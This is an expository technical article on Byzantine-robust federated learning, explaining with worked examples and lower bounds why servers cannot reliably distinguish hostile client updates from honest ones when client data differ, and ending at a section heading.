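# How differing client data opens federated learning to manipulation

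## Federated training, differing data and hostile participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. The owners, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the model to the clients, and each sends back an update, a vector of numbers that describes how its own data would change the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, whose photographs and typed text are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or sensors, and each will probably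 help train a given model only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations that take part in many rounds of training.

Federated learning keeps raw data private, so the server cannot inspect the examples behind an update. Clients' data usually differ, which makes honest updates differ too, and a client that wants to spoil the model can submit a harmful update that looks like the result of unusual data. If every client held similar data, honest updates would resemble one another and a strange one would stand out.

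### One round of training

Write θ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ for the loss of client $i$, that is, the model's average error on that client's own examples. Training repeats the following round, here in the five steps that Avent and colleagues give:

1. The server selects some clients. For phones these might be devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, usually 50 to 5,000 of them.
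2. The server sends them the current parameters $\theta_t$ and a training program.
3. Each client computes an update from its local data. In the simplest case this is the gradient $g_i = \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_t)$, the direction in which the client's own loss rises fastest.
4. The server combines the updates into one vector.
5. The server moves the model a short way against that vector.

If client $i$ holds $m_i$ of the $m$ examples in total, the last two steps come to

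$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, g_i ,$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds.

McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. In their better-known algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), each client takes several gradient steps before reporting, and the server then averages the resulting models. The extra local work reduces communication. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 85 per cent accuracy after 2,000 rounds, whereas ordinary training on the pooled data needed 99,000 updates. That test gave every client a random sample of the photographs. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that when the data differ, the local steps move each client's model towards the optimum for its own data, and the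 average of these models can lie far from the optimum for everyone.

### How client data differ

Each example consists of features $x$ (an image, the words typed so far) and a label $y$ (a diagnosis, the next word). Client $i$ draws its examples from a distribution $P_i(x, y)$. If all the clients draw independently from the same distribution, the data are independent and identically distributed, or IID; otherwise they are non-IID, or heterogeneous. Data can be non-IID in several ways, which do not all cause the same problems.

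With label skew, some labels are more common at one client than at another. Li and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, which may be more common in Southern Hemisphere countries because of the ozone hole, so a hospital there sees more positive cases. On phones, one demographic uses emoji that another never uses.

Feature skew means that the inputs differ between clients. For example, two people write the same word with different slant and stroke width, though a reader would transcribe both alike. Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022) describe a medical version in *FLamby*, a collection of medical datasets that keeps the original boundaries between sites. Laboratories stain, store and scan tissue slides differently, and their patients differ too. In a related case, the same label covers different features. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the hypothetical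 example of a hospital whose diabetic patients are mostly well off and have better control of their blood sugar than diabetics elsewhere, so their records look different even though the diagnosis is the same.

Clients also hold different amounts of data. One of the *FLamby* datasets contains skin images from six hospitals, of which the largest contributor supplies 12,413 and another only 439. The amount of data on phones also varies, since some owners type much more than others.

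The remaining case is conflicting labels, where the same input has different answers at different clients. Two phone owners may begin a message with the same words but continue it differently, so the correct next word for one is an error for the other. *Federated Multi-organ Segmentation with Inconsistent Labels* (2022) points out that clinical sites often follow different annotation protocols. For example, one site might outline an organ that another leaves as background.

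Conflicting labels are a more fundamental problem than other differences in client data. Under feature skew, as Avent and colleagues observe, one correct rule still links inputs to labels, and a single model can in principle learn it. When labels conflict, no such rule exists, because honest clients' data favour different answers. Serving them all may then require some form of personalisation, with a separate model for each client. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) simulated annotation disagreements by swapping a fraction of the labels at selected clients, which a hostile client could also do. Its method coped with moderate disagreement but lost accuracy when the mismatch became widespread.

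### Imitating skew in experiments

Most experiments divide a public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients. Most clients then had examples of only two digits. The researchers called this split pathological, and some later experiments go further and give each client a single class.

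In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used a smoother method, drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one). Its parameter α controls the skew. As α approaches zero, each client holds only one class, and as α grows without limit, all clients hold the same mixture. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached 30.1 per cent accuracy, against 86 per cent for central training, even though no client was hostile. Adding momentum at the server (a running accumulation of past updates) raised accuracy to 76.9 per cent.

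The same α can produce different kinds of split, depending on how the shares are drawn. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affect federated training, describes a version that takes each class in turn and draws the share each client receives. With five clients, the shares of one class might be 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03, so the second client gets about half of that class and the fifth almost none. Repeating this for every class gives clients unequal totals as well as unequal mixtures, whereas Hsu and colleagues held the totals equal. The papers covered by the review use values of α from 0.01 to 10,000, and above about 100 the clients are nearly identical. A claim that a method works "on non-IID data" therefore means little without α and the method used to draw the shares. It also helps to measure the resulting differences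 directly, as *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) does with the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that do not overlap.

A Dirichlet split over classes changes the proportions of labels but not the label of any image, so it cannot produce conflicting sources. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed α often gives faster and smoother convergence than real deployments do, and they recommend using natural boundaries between clients wherever these exist. Results from Dirichlet splits are therefore mainly evidence about label skew. This evidence is useful because Li and colleagues found label skew harder for federated algorithms than unequal amounts of data, but it does not show how a method would behave among hospitals that annotate differently.

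### Hostile clients and the honest average loss

In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, whether from malice or because its hardware or software has failed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) set out the usual threat model in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, with $n$ clients, of which $f$ are Byzantine. The Byzantine clients can ignore the protocol and send any update, can collude, and may know the states of all the other clients. The set of Byzantine clients stays fixed during training. The server follows the protocol but does not know which clients are Byzantine.

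This model is deliberately pessimistic, since someone who controls a few phones would not normally see what the other phones send. But a guarantee against the stronger adversary also covers the weaker one, and it does not depend on guesses about what an attacker has found out. The model limits only the fraction $f/n$ of hostile clients, which must stay below one half because no method can give a general guarantee once half the clients are hostile. In the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, 5 of the 25 clients were hostile. Whether such a fraction is realistic depends on how easily someone can join. In *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) list "Sybil" clients among the possible insiders, where one party joins under many identities and so controls a larger fraction of the clients with little effort.

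What should the server aim at under these conditions? It makes no sense to minimise the average loss over all clients, because a Byzantine client can behave as though it had any loss function whatever. The usual target is the honest average loss. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, whose number $|\mathcal{H}|$ is $n-f$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

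and robust training tries to find parameters that make this small. Each honest client counts equally here, whatever the size of its dataset, in contrast to the weights $m_i/m$ in FedAvg. (A server that never sees the data would in any case have to take a client's word for $m_i$.)

Under this definition, an honest hospital with very unusual patients belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, and its loss enters the average like any other. A defence that discards its updates along with the hostile ones therefore moves away from the target, even if it keeps every attacker out. The server can err by admitting attackers or by excluding honest clients, so excluding more clients is not automatically safer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) stress in *Robust Distributed Learning* that even an approximate minimum is generally unattainable unless we assume some limit on how much the honest clients differ.

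### Gradient dissimilarity

The standard way to state such a limit compares gradients instead of data. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of client $i$'s loss at θ, and let $\bar g$ be the mean of these gradients over the honest clients, which is also the gradient of the honest average loss. Honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\bar g\|^2 .$$

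The left side is the variance of the honest gradients, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The right side is a constant plus a term that may grow with the squared length of that mean. Most earlier work on robustness assumed the special case B = 0, in which $G^2$ alone bounds the variance everywhere.

A small example shows what the constants stand for. Let the model be a single number θ, and let two honest clients have the losses $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$. The first client's best model is 1 and the second's is −1. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $\theta+1$, so the mean gradient is θ and the variance is 1 at every θ, which means G = 1 and B = 0 suffice. Even at θ = 0, where the honest average loss is smallest, a gradient step on the first client's loss would raise θ and a step on the second's would lower it.

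The second example comes from Allouah and colleagues, who use it to show that a constant bound can fail in ordinary least-squares regression. The two clients' data give them the gradients θ and 0. The mean is θ/2 and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once θ is large enough. But $\theta^2/4$ is also the square of the mean gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. One client's loss is curved and the other's is flat, so θ = 0 minimizes both, and the difference between their gradients vanishes as training approaches that point. Roughly, B reflects differences in how steeply the honest clients' losses rise, and G reflects the distance between their best models, so conflicting sources mainly affect G.

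### Rules for combining updates

If the server has a defence, it is usually in the fourth step of the round. The aggregation rule is the function that combines the clients' updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ into one vector, and a robust aggregation rule limits what a few Byzantine clients can do to the result. Six rules appear often in the literature.

- The mean adds the updates and divides by $n$. It offers no protection, but it is the rule that plain federated training uses, with or without weights for the size of each dataset.
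- Krum returns one of the updates it receives. For each update the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, and it keeps the update with the smallest total.
- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value among the clients. The resulting vector need not match any client's update.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.
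- The geometric median is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \|v-u_i\|$ to all the updates. No general formula gives it, so the server approximates it in several passes.
- Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ of the answer, for instance the previous round's result, and shortens every deviation from it that exceeds a radius τ:

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i}(u_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u_i-v\|}\right).$$

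Under this last rule, no client can move the result more than $\tau/n$ from the guess, however large its update. How well the rule works depends heavily on the quality of the guess and the choice of $\tau$.

An example with one parameter and five clients shows how differently a hostile client can affect the mean and the median. Suppose four honest clients send 2, 3, 4 and 6, whose mean is 3.75, and a hostile fifth client sends 100. The mean of all five values is 23, while the median is 4. If the hostile client sends −100 instead, the mean becomes −17 and the median 3.

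The attacker's control over the mean is complete. To make it equal any chosen number $a$, the attacker sends $5a-15$; with −33.75 it reverses the honest step exactly. The median, by contrast, stays between 3 and 4 whatever the fifth client sends. The other rules behave much like the median here (with $f=1$ for Krum and the trimmed mean, and $v=3$ and τ = 2 for clipping):

| Rule | Hostile client sends 100 | Hostile client sends −100 |
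|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 | −17 |
| Krum | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.33 | 3 |
| Geometric median (in one dimension, the median) | 4 | 3 |
| Centred clipping | 3.8 | 3 |

All five robust rules give a result within one unit of the honest mean, but the honest numbers were already close together. If the honest client that sent 6 had sent 60, the honest mean would be 17.25, but the median, including the hostile client's 100, would still be 4.

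Most early guarantees did not cover clients with differently distributed data. Karimireddy and colleagues trace work on robust aggregation to Krum, proposed in 2017, and a 2018 analysis of the coordinate-wise median, and they report that most defences before their paper assumed identically distributed data. Under that assumption, honest updates differ only because each client computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples. Larger batches and averaging over time reduce this noise until the honest updates form a tight cluster, so the good behaviour in the table is to be expected. When the distributions differ, the gradients disagree even if every client uses all its data. Dang and colleagues, writing in 2026, still list tightly clustered honest updates as an assumption behind many robust rules, and they add that under severe heterogeneity an honest update may look like the outlier.

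## Why a server cannot always tell unusual clients from hostile ones

A server should ignore a very unusual update if the client that sent it is hostile but use it if the client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server cannot distinguish these cases, and turn the argument into a theorem. The proof constructs a set of messages that could have come from either of two different groups of honest clients. The server has to give one answer to those messages, and if the groups have different best models, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

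### One set of updates, two possible honest groups

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter θ, and the server knows that at most two of them are hostile. Clients 1 and 2 behave as if their loss were $\frac12(\theta-8)^2$, and clients 3 to 10 behave as if theirs were $\frac12\theta^2$. Whenever the server sends out θ, it receives the gradient $\theta-8$ from two clients and the gradient θ from the other eight.

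Perhaps clients 1–8 are honest and clients 9 and 10 are hostile. The honest average loss is then

$$\frac18\left[2\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-8)^2+6\cdot\tfrac12\theta^2\right]=\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2+6,$$

and the best model is 2. Or perhaps clients 3–10 are honest and clients 1 and 2 are hostile. In that case the honest average loss is $\frac12\theta^2$ and the best model is 0. Both explanations fit everything the server receives.

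A model's excess loss is how far its average loss over the honest clients exceeds the minimum. If the server chooses θ, the excess loss is $\frac12(\theta-2)^2$ if clients 1–8 are honest and $\frac12\theta^2$ if clients 3–10 are. Both are 0.5 at θ = 1, and moving θ in either direction raises one of them, so 0.5 is the smallest excess loss the server can guarantee. Choosing θ at random does not help, because the two excess losses add up to $(\theta-1)^2+1$, which is never below 1, so at least one of them still averages 0.5 or more.

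More rounds of training do not help either. Hostile clients answer every θ consistently with their pretended loss, so further rounds give the server no new information. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their bound holds however many gradients the server collects. Even having clients upload their raw data would not be enough, since a hostile client could invent examples with exactly the loss it claims. The server would still need independent evidence about whose data are genuine.

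If clients 1–8 are honest, the two hostile clients look ordinary, so a server that discards the two most unusual clients removes two honest ones and keeps both hostile ones. The table below shows the model that each aggregation rule described earlier produces in this example.

| Rule | Final model | Excess loss if clients 1–8 are honest | Excess loss if clients 3–10 are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
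| Mean | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Krum, median, trimmed mean, geometric median | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Centred clipping around the median, τ = 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean follow the larger group, which is ideal if that group is entirely honest but gives an error of 2 if it is not. The plain mean has a smaller error in its worse case than they do in theirs, but only because these hostile clients send only plausible gradients. Clients without that restriction could move the mean anywhere. Clipping gives the best compromise, but only with a radius fitted to these particular numbers.

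If clients 1–8 are honest, they disagree enough that even the best model leaves an average loss of 6, with 18 for each of clients 1 and 2 and 2 for each of the other six. The unavoidable 0.5 is small by comparison. If clients 3–10 are honest, the best model would have no loss, so the whole 0.5 is due to the possibility of attack.

### The lower bounds

The same calculation works for any $n$ and $f$. Let $f$ clients behave as if their loss were $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ and the rest as if theirs were $\frac12\theta^2$. If those $f$ clients are honest and $f$ of the others are hostile, the best model is $fz/(n-f)$. If those $f$ clients are the hostile ones, it is 0. Halfway between, the excess loss is

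$$\frac12\left(\frac{fz}{2(n-f)}\right)^2=\frac{f^2z^2}{8(n-f)^2}.$$

The variance of the honest gradients, when they do disagree, is $G^2=\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}z^2$. Substituting this for $z^2$ gives an unavoidable excess loss of

$$\frac18\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot G^2 .$$

In the ten-client example, the honest gradients are $\theta-8$ twice and $\theta$ six times. Their mean is $\theta-2$. Two lie 6 below it and six lie 2 above it, so the variance is $(2\cdot36+6\cdot4)/8=12$. The formula then gives $\frac18\cdot\frac26\cdot12=0.5$, as before. The lower bound that Allouah and colleagues published has the same value when $B=0$. Their bound also includes a factor $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the honest average loss, which is 1 here. When that loss is flatter, two models can be further apart for the same difference in gradients.

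The $n-2f$ clients that are honest under both explanations, clients 3–8 in the example, limit how far apart the two possible answers can be. With ten clients and $G^2=12$, the unavoidable excess loss is 0.19 for one hostile client, 0.5 for two, 1.125 for three and 3 for four. With five hostile clients, no client is honest under both explanations, and each half of the clients can agree perfectly on a model arbitrarily far from the other half's. This is why no guarantee is possible once half the clients are hostile, which is the familiar limit.

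Karimireddy and colleagues proved an earlier version. They write δ for the hostile fraction $f/n$ and ζ for the bound called G here, with B = 0, and they show that any algorithm must accept an excess loss of order

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

in the worst case. (The proof ends with the constant ¼, where the excess loss of a quadratic requires ⅛; the order is the same.) Their pair of explanations differs from the one above in an instructive way, because in one of them nobody is hostile. Applied to the ten clients, the best model is 1.6 if all are honest and 0 if clients 1 and 2 are hostile, so a server that allows for both should choose 0.8 and accept an excess loss of 0.32. It therefore pays for protection even when no attack takes place. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, make the related observation that a server cannot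 in general tell whether the number of hostile clients is exactly $f$ or smaller.

Neural networks do not have the bowl-shaped losses of these examples, and even without attackers, training is not guaranteed to find the lowest point of their losses. Training usually aims instead for a stationary point, where the honest gradients average to zero. Allouah and colleagues extend their bound to this case, showing that the squared length of the mean honest gradient can remain as large as $\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$. In the ten-client example this is 1, which matches the mean honest gradient of −1 or +1 at θ = 1, depending on who is honest.

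The server can be forced into a larger error than the published lower bound guarantees. Suppose clients 9 and 10 behave as if their loss were $\frac12(\theta+8)^2$, while the other eight behave as before. The best model is 2 if clients 1–8 are honest and −2 if clients 3–10 are. The variance of the honest gradients is still 12, but the best compromise, θ = 0, now has an excess loss of 2, four times the lower bound. With an ideal aggregation rule, the excess loss can be no higher, because Allouah and colleagues' upper bound for such a rule is also 2.

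### Unequal curvature and the breakdown point

So far every client's loss has had the same curvature, but real clients vary. A hospital that has never seen a certain disease has almost no data that affects the parameters a model uses to recognise it, so its loss is nearly flat in those directions and its gradient there is close to zero. The hospital is honest, but its updates do almost nothing to counter changes that other clients make to those parameters.

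In another example with ten clients, two of them hostile, clients 3–8 have completely flat losses, so they send a gradient of zero for every θ. Clients 1 and 2 behave as if their loss were $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, and clients 9 and 10 as if theirs were $\frac12\theta^2$. If clients 1–8 are honest, the honest average loss is $\frac18(\theta-z)^2$ and the best model is $z$. If clients 3–10 are honest, it is $\frac18\theta^2$ and the best model is 0. The compromise $z/2$ has an excess loss of $z^2/32$ in either case. That is 2 for $z=8$ and 200 for $z=80$, and it has no upper bound because $z$ can be arbitrarily large. Hostile clients make up only a fifth of the total, but they make up half of the clients with any evidence about θ.

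Gradient dissimilarity captures this through B. If clients 1–8 are honest, two of their gradients are $\theta-z$ and six are 0. The mean is $(\theta-z)/4$ and the variance is $\frac{3}{16}(\theta-z)^2$, exactly three times the square of the mean. The condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = 3 for any $z$. G is zero because a single model, θ = $z$, minimises the loss of all eight honest clients, but the server still cannot find that model.

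The fraction of hostile clients at which no bounded guarantee remains is the breakdown point. The term can also describe a single algorithm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, define it as the smallest hostile fraction at which the expected distance from the best model becomes infinite in the long run. For identically distributed data they list one half for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, but one third for a more elaborate method, which they call No-Regret. Allouah and colleagues' result is stronger in that it limits every algorithm. Under (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, a bounded guarantee is possible only if

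$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and even then the excess loss in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

With B² = 3 the breakdown point is 1/5, which is where the two hostile clients in the flat example already stand. For B² = 1 it is a third, for B² = 2 a quarter and for B² = 8 a tenth. The guarantee also weakens well before that point. With ten clients, two of them hostile, $G^2=12$ and μ = 1, the lower bound on the excess loss is:

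| B² | Breakdown point | Unavoidable excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.204 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | no limit |

The published proof uses the same three groups of clients, except that the middle group's losses are nearly flat, with curvature $1/K$. Below the breakdown point, B limits how large $K$ can be, and the best permitted choice of $K$ yields the formula. At or above it, $K$ can be arbitrarily large. Allouah and colleagues let the distance between the minima grow with $K$, which makes the error unbounded.

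### A test with one digit per client

Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which training failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile, well short of half, whichever of four aggregation rules the server used. They took a tenth of the MNIST images and gave each of ten honest clients the examples of a single digit. They then added between one and nine hostile clients that used sign flipping, sending gradients with the sign reversed. The model was logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, trained for 500 steps. The four rules were Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Before applying any of them, the server used nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those most similar to it.

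There were always ten honest clients, so the hostile share jumped from 3 of 13 (23 per cent) to 4 of 14 (29 per cent), the first tested share above a quarter. In the paper's appendix, the failure comes slightly earlier, "even before" a quarter, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Either way, it is far below one half. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2.

The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it does not confirm that B² was about 2 or that a better algorithm would also have failed. Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B for this kind of task by measuring gradients at 101 points on a line between a distant starting model and the trained one. However, they searched only among values of B for which the error bound stays finite, so the estimate could not have predicted a breakdown. The theorem also concerns hostile clients whose messages could have come from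 honest data, and sign-flipping clients do not send such messages. When a loss is convex, moving the model in some direction can never reduce the gradient in that direction, but the gradient that a sign-flipping client reports falls. A server that compared each client's updates from one round to the next could in principle have caught these attackers. The result is therefore better evidence about the four rules, which consider each round by itself, than about what is impossible for any algorithm.

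Training can also converge when more than a quarter of the clients are hostile. In a second experiment, on a small regression dataset, Allouah and colleagues gave seven honest clients one data point each and added three hostile clients, 30 per cent of the total. Training with the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing converged under all four attacks they tried, including sign flipping. One possible reason is that this experiment used much stronger regularisation than the one with digits. Regularisation penalises large parameters, which adds the same curvature to every client's loss and counteracts the flatness that lowers the breakdown point.

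### When exact recovery is possible

The two-groups argument fails if both groups have the same best model. Gupta and Vaidya's precise version of this condition, 2f-redundancy, requires any $n-2f$ or more honest clients to have the same best model (or set of best models) as all the honest clients together. The threshold is $n-2f$ because two possible honest groups of $n-f$ clients share at least that many members. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) proves that 2f-redundancy is necessary and sufficient for finding the exact minimum of the honest clients' average loss.

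The two-groups argument also shows that the condition is necessary. To see why it is sufficient, imagine a server that knows the loss function each client claims to have. The server looks for a group of $n-f$ clients in which every subgroup of at least $n-2f$ has the same best model as the whole group. The honest clients form such a group, so the server can always find one. If it finds a different group, that group contains at most $f$ hostile clients and hence at least $n-2f$ honest ones. The best model for those honest clients is already the right answer, and the whole group has the same best model, even if some of its members are hostile.

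This method takes too much computation to be practical. With 25 clients, 5 of them hostile, the server must consider 53,130 groups, each with 15,504 subgroups of the smallest size alone. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* therefore also presents algorithms that need less computation but stronger assumptions about the losses. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) deals with clients that train without a central server. Its guarantee also requires more than redundancy, since a further quantity, the fault-tolerance margin, must be positive.

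Both of the earlier examples violate redundancy, for different reasons. In the first, the best value of θ is 0 for clients 3–8 alone but 2 when clients 1 and 2 are included, so the honest clients have conflicting best models. In the flat example, one model suits every honest client, but any θ fits clients 3–8 equally well. Redundancy therefore requires both agreement among honest clients and, for each parameter, at least $f+1$ honest clients whose data determine it, because otherwise leaving out $f$ clients can leave it undetermined. The MNIST test did not meet this requirement even with a single attacker, because only one honest client held each digit and leaving out that client changes the best model.

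Researchers disagree somewhat about how often real clients are redundant in this sense. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Gupta and Vaidya's remark that such redundancy "occurs naturally" in distributed sensing and learning. Liu and colleagues agree that the condition holds when all clients draw data from the same distribution, but they say this is rare in practice and call exact recovery in realistic learning "extremely difficult (if not impossible)". According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021), clients with differing data can also meet the condition, as long as the data of any $n-2f$ honest clients are enough to solve the whole problem.

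The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider how the data differ. Sensors that observe one object from different angles can be redundant, because the correct answer is the same for all of them and any large enough subset is sufficient to determine it. The same could be true of clients whose inputs differ but whose labels follow one common rule, if enough clients cover each part of that rule. Honest clients whose labels conflict will generally lack this redundancy, however many examples they collect.

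Even with one common distribution, redundancy is exact only for the distribution itself, since two finite samples from it have slightly different best models. Zhu and colleagues show how large the resulting error must be. If each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples and the model has $p$ parameters, then no algorithm can guarantee a distance from the best model smaller than the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac1s+\frac{p}{ns}} .$$

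This distance halves if each client has four times as many examples, and it disappears with unlimited data. In the ten-client example, more data would make no difference, because clients 1 and 2, if honest, would still favour θ = 8.

Liu and colleagues relax the condition to cover imperfect redundancy. The clients have (2f, ε)-redundancy if reducing a group of $n-f$ clients to any subgroup of at least $n-2f$ moves the best model by at most ε. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε for clients that lack this property, and that an algorithm can achieve an error of at most 2ε for clients that have it. The variant with optima at 8, 0 and −8 illustrates the lower limit. If clients 1–8 are honest, leaving out clients 1 and 2 moves their best model from 2 to 0, so ε is 2, and the server's compromise θ = 0 is 2 away from both possible answers.

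Liu and colleagues measure error by distance from the best model rather than by excess loss, because multiplying every loss by ten makes the excess loss ten times larger but leaves the best model unchanged. The loss may matter more to someone who uses the model, though, because a large error in a parameter that hardly affects predictions does little harm.

### What the worst case leaves open

The lower bounds establish that, for a given G and B, some set of clients with those values suffers the stated damage under some attack. They do not imply that every federated system with those values would. A real group of hospitals may have losses for which an attacker can do much less damage.

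Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can avoid their lower bound and converge exactly if one model minimises every honest client's loss, so that G = 0, and B is small enough. As training approaches that model, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so a hostile update large enough to matter becomes easier to spot. The researchers argue that these conditions are realistic for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the training data. However, the result requires $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. With one hostile client in five and $c=1$, B² must be below 1/12, which is far stricter than the value of 3 at which the breakdown point falls to one fifth. Overparameterisation also does not help when honest clients' labels conflict, since no single model can then fit them all.

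In the proofs, the server also cannot tell the attackers from honest clients, because every message they send, in every round, is one that an honest client with a particular dataset would have sent. Attackers who send other messages lose some of this protection. Suppose the server in the first ten-client example knows that the variance of the eight honest gradients never exceeds 12. Then no two honest gradients can differ by more than 13.9. Since at most two clients are hostile, an update further than this from those of three other clients must be hostile. If the server identifies and removes one of the two hostile clients, the lower bound falls from 0.5 to 0.21. If it removes both, it is left with the honest average. Servers rarely know such a limit in advance, and knowing it would not expose attackers who stay within it. But those attackers have to forgo larger updates, so they can push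 the model only as far as some plausible honest dataset would.

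## How a small bias in each round shifts the final model

Attackers who stay within the spread of honest updates can change the model only a little in any single round. But training takes many rounds, and small changes that always point the same way add up to lasting damage.

### Bias and noise

Take a model with one parameter and an honest average loss of $\frac12(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta-\theta^*$. The learning rate is 0.1, and attackers shift the combined update by −0.5 in every round. If $d_t$ is the displacement $\theta_t-\theta^*$, each round gives

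$$d_{t+1}=d_t-0.1\,(d_t-0.5)=0.9\,d_t+0.05 .$$

If training starts at the best model, so that $d_0=0$, then $d_t=0.5\,(1-0.9^t)$. The displacement is 0.05 after one round and 0.33 after ten, and it approaches 0.5. It goes no further because the honest gradient there is also 0.5 and cancels the bias.

Random errors of the same size do much less harm. If the error in each round is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the displacement fluctuates around zero with a long-run standard deviation of 0.11. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces this to 0.035. The lower rate only slows the effect of a steady bias, which still moves the model by 0.5 in the end but now takes about 105 rounds to move it by 0.33.

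The damage also depends on the curvature μ of the loss. A bias of size $b$ displaces the model by $b/\mu$ and causes an excess loss of $b^2/(2\mu)$. A bias of 0.5 therefore moves the model by 0.5 when the curvature is 1 and by 5 when it is 0.1. In a flat direction, the honest clients' gradients don't oppose the bias, so the displacement grows by 0.05 a round without limit. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this accumulation when clients' data are identically distributed. The bias is hard to detect in any one round, but it eventually makes training diverge.

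When clients' data differ, a robust aggregation rule can introduce such a bias by itself. In the earlier example with ten clients, two sent the gradient $\theta-8$ and eight sent $\theta$. If clients 1–8 are honest, their mean gradient is $\theta-2$, but the median is $\theta$. The median is therefore 2 too high in every round, and training ends at 0 instead of 2.

### The robustness coefficient

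To bound the final error, we first need to bound the bias in one round. Allouah and colleagues use the following property. An aggregation rule $F$ is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\left\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\right\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|u_i-\bar u_S\right\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the mean update in $S$. The number κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set of that size.

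This requirement keeps κ from being arbitrarily small, as the ten clients show. Clients 3–10 all send θ, so the variance in that set is zero and an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return exactly θ. But clients 1–8 could also be the honest ones. Their mean is $\theta-2$ and their variance is 12, so the rule's squared error is 4, and κ must be at least 4/12, or 1/3. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives

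$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

The guarantees for common rules are much weaker than this. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, list known formulas for κ. With two hostile clients out of ten, these formulas give 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, and 8 for Krum. These figures are proven upper bounds, so the rules may do better on particular updates, as the median does in the example. Mixing similar updates before applying a rule can reduce κ to the same order as the best possible value.

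### A bound for robust gradient descent
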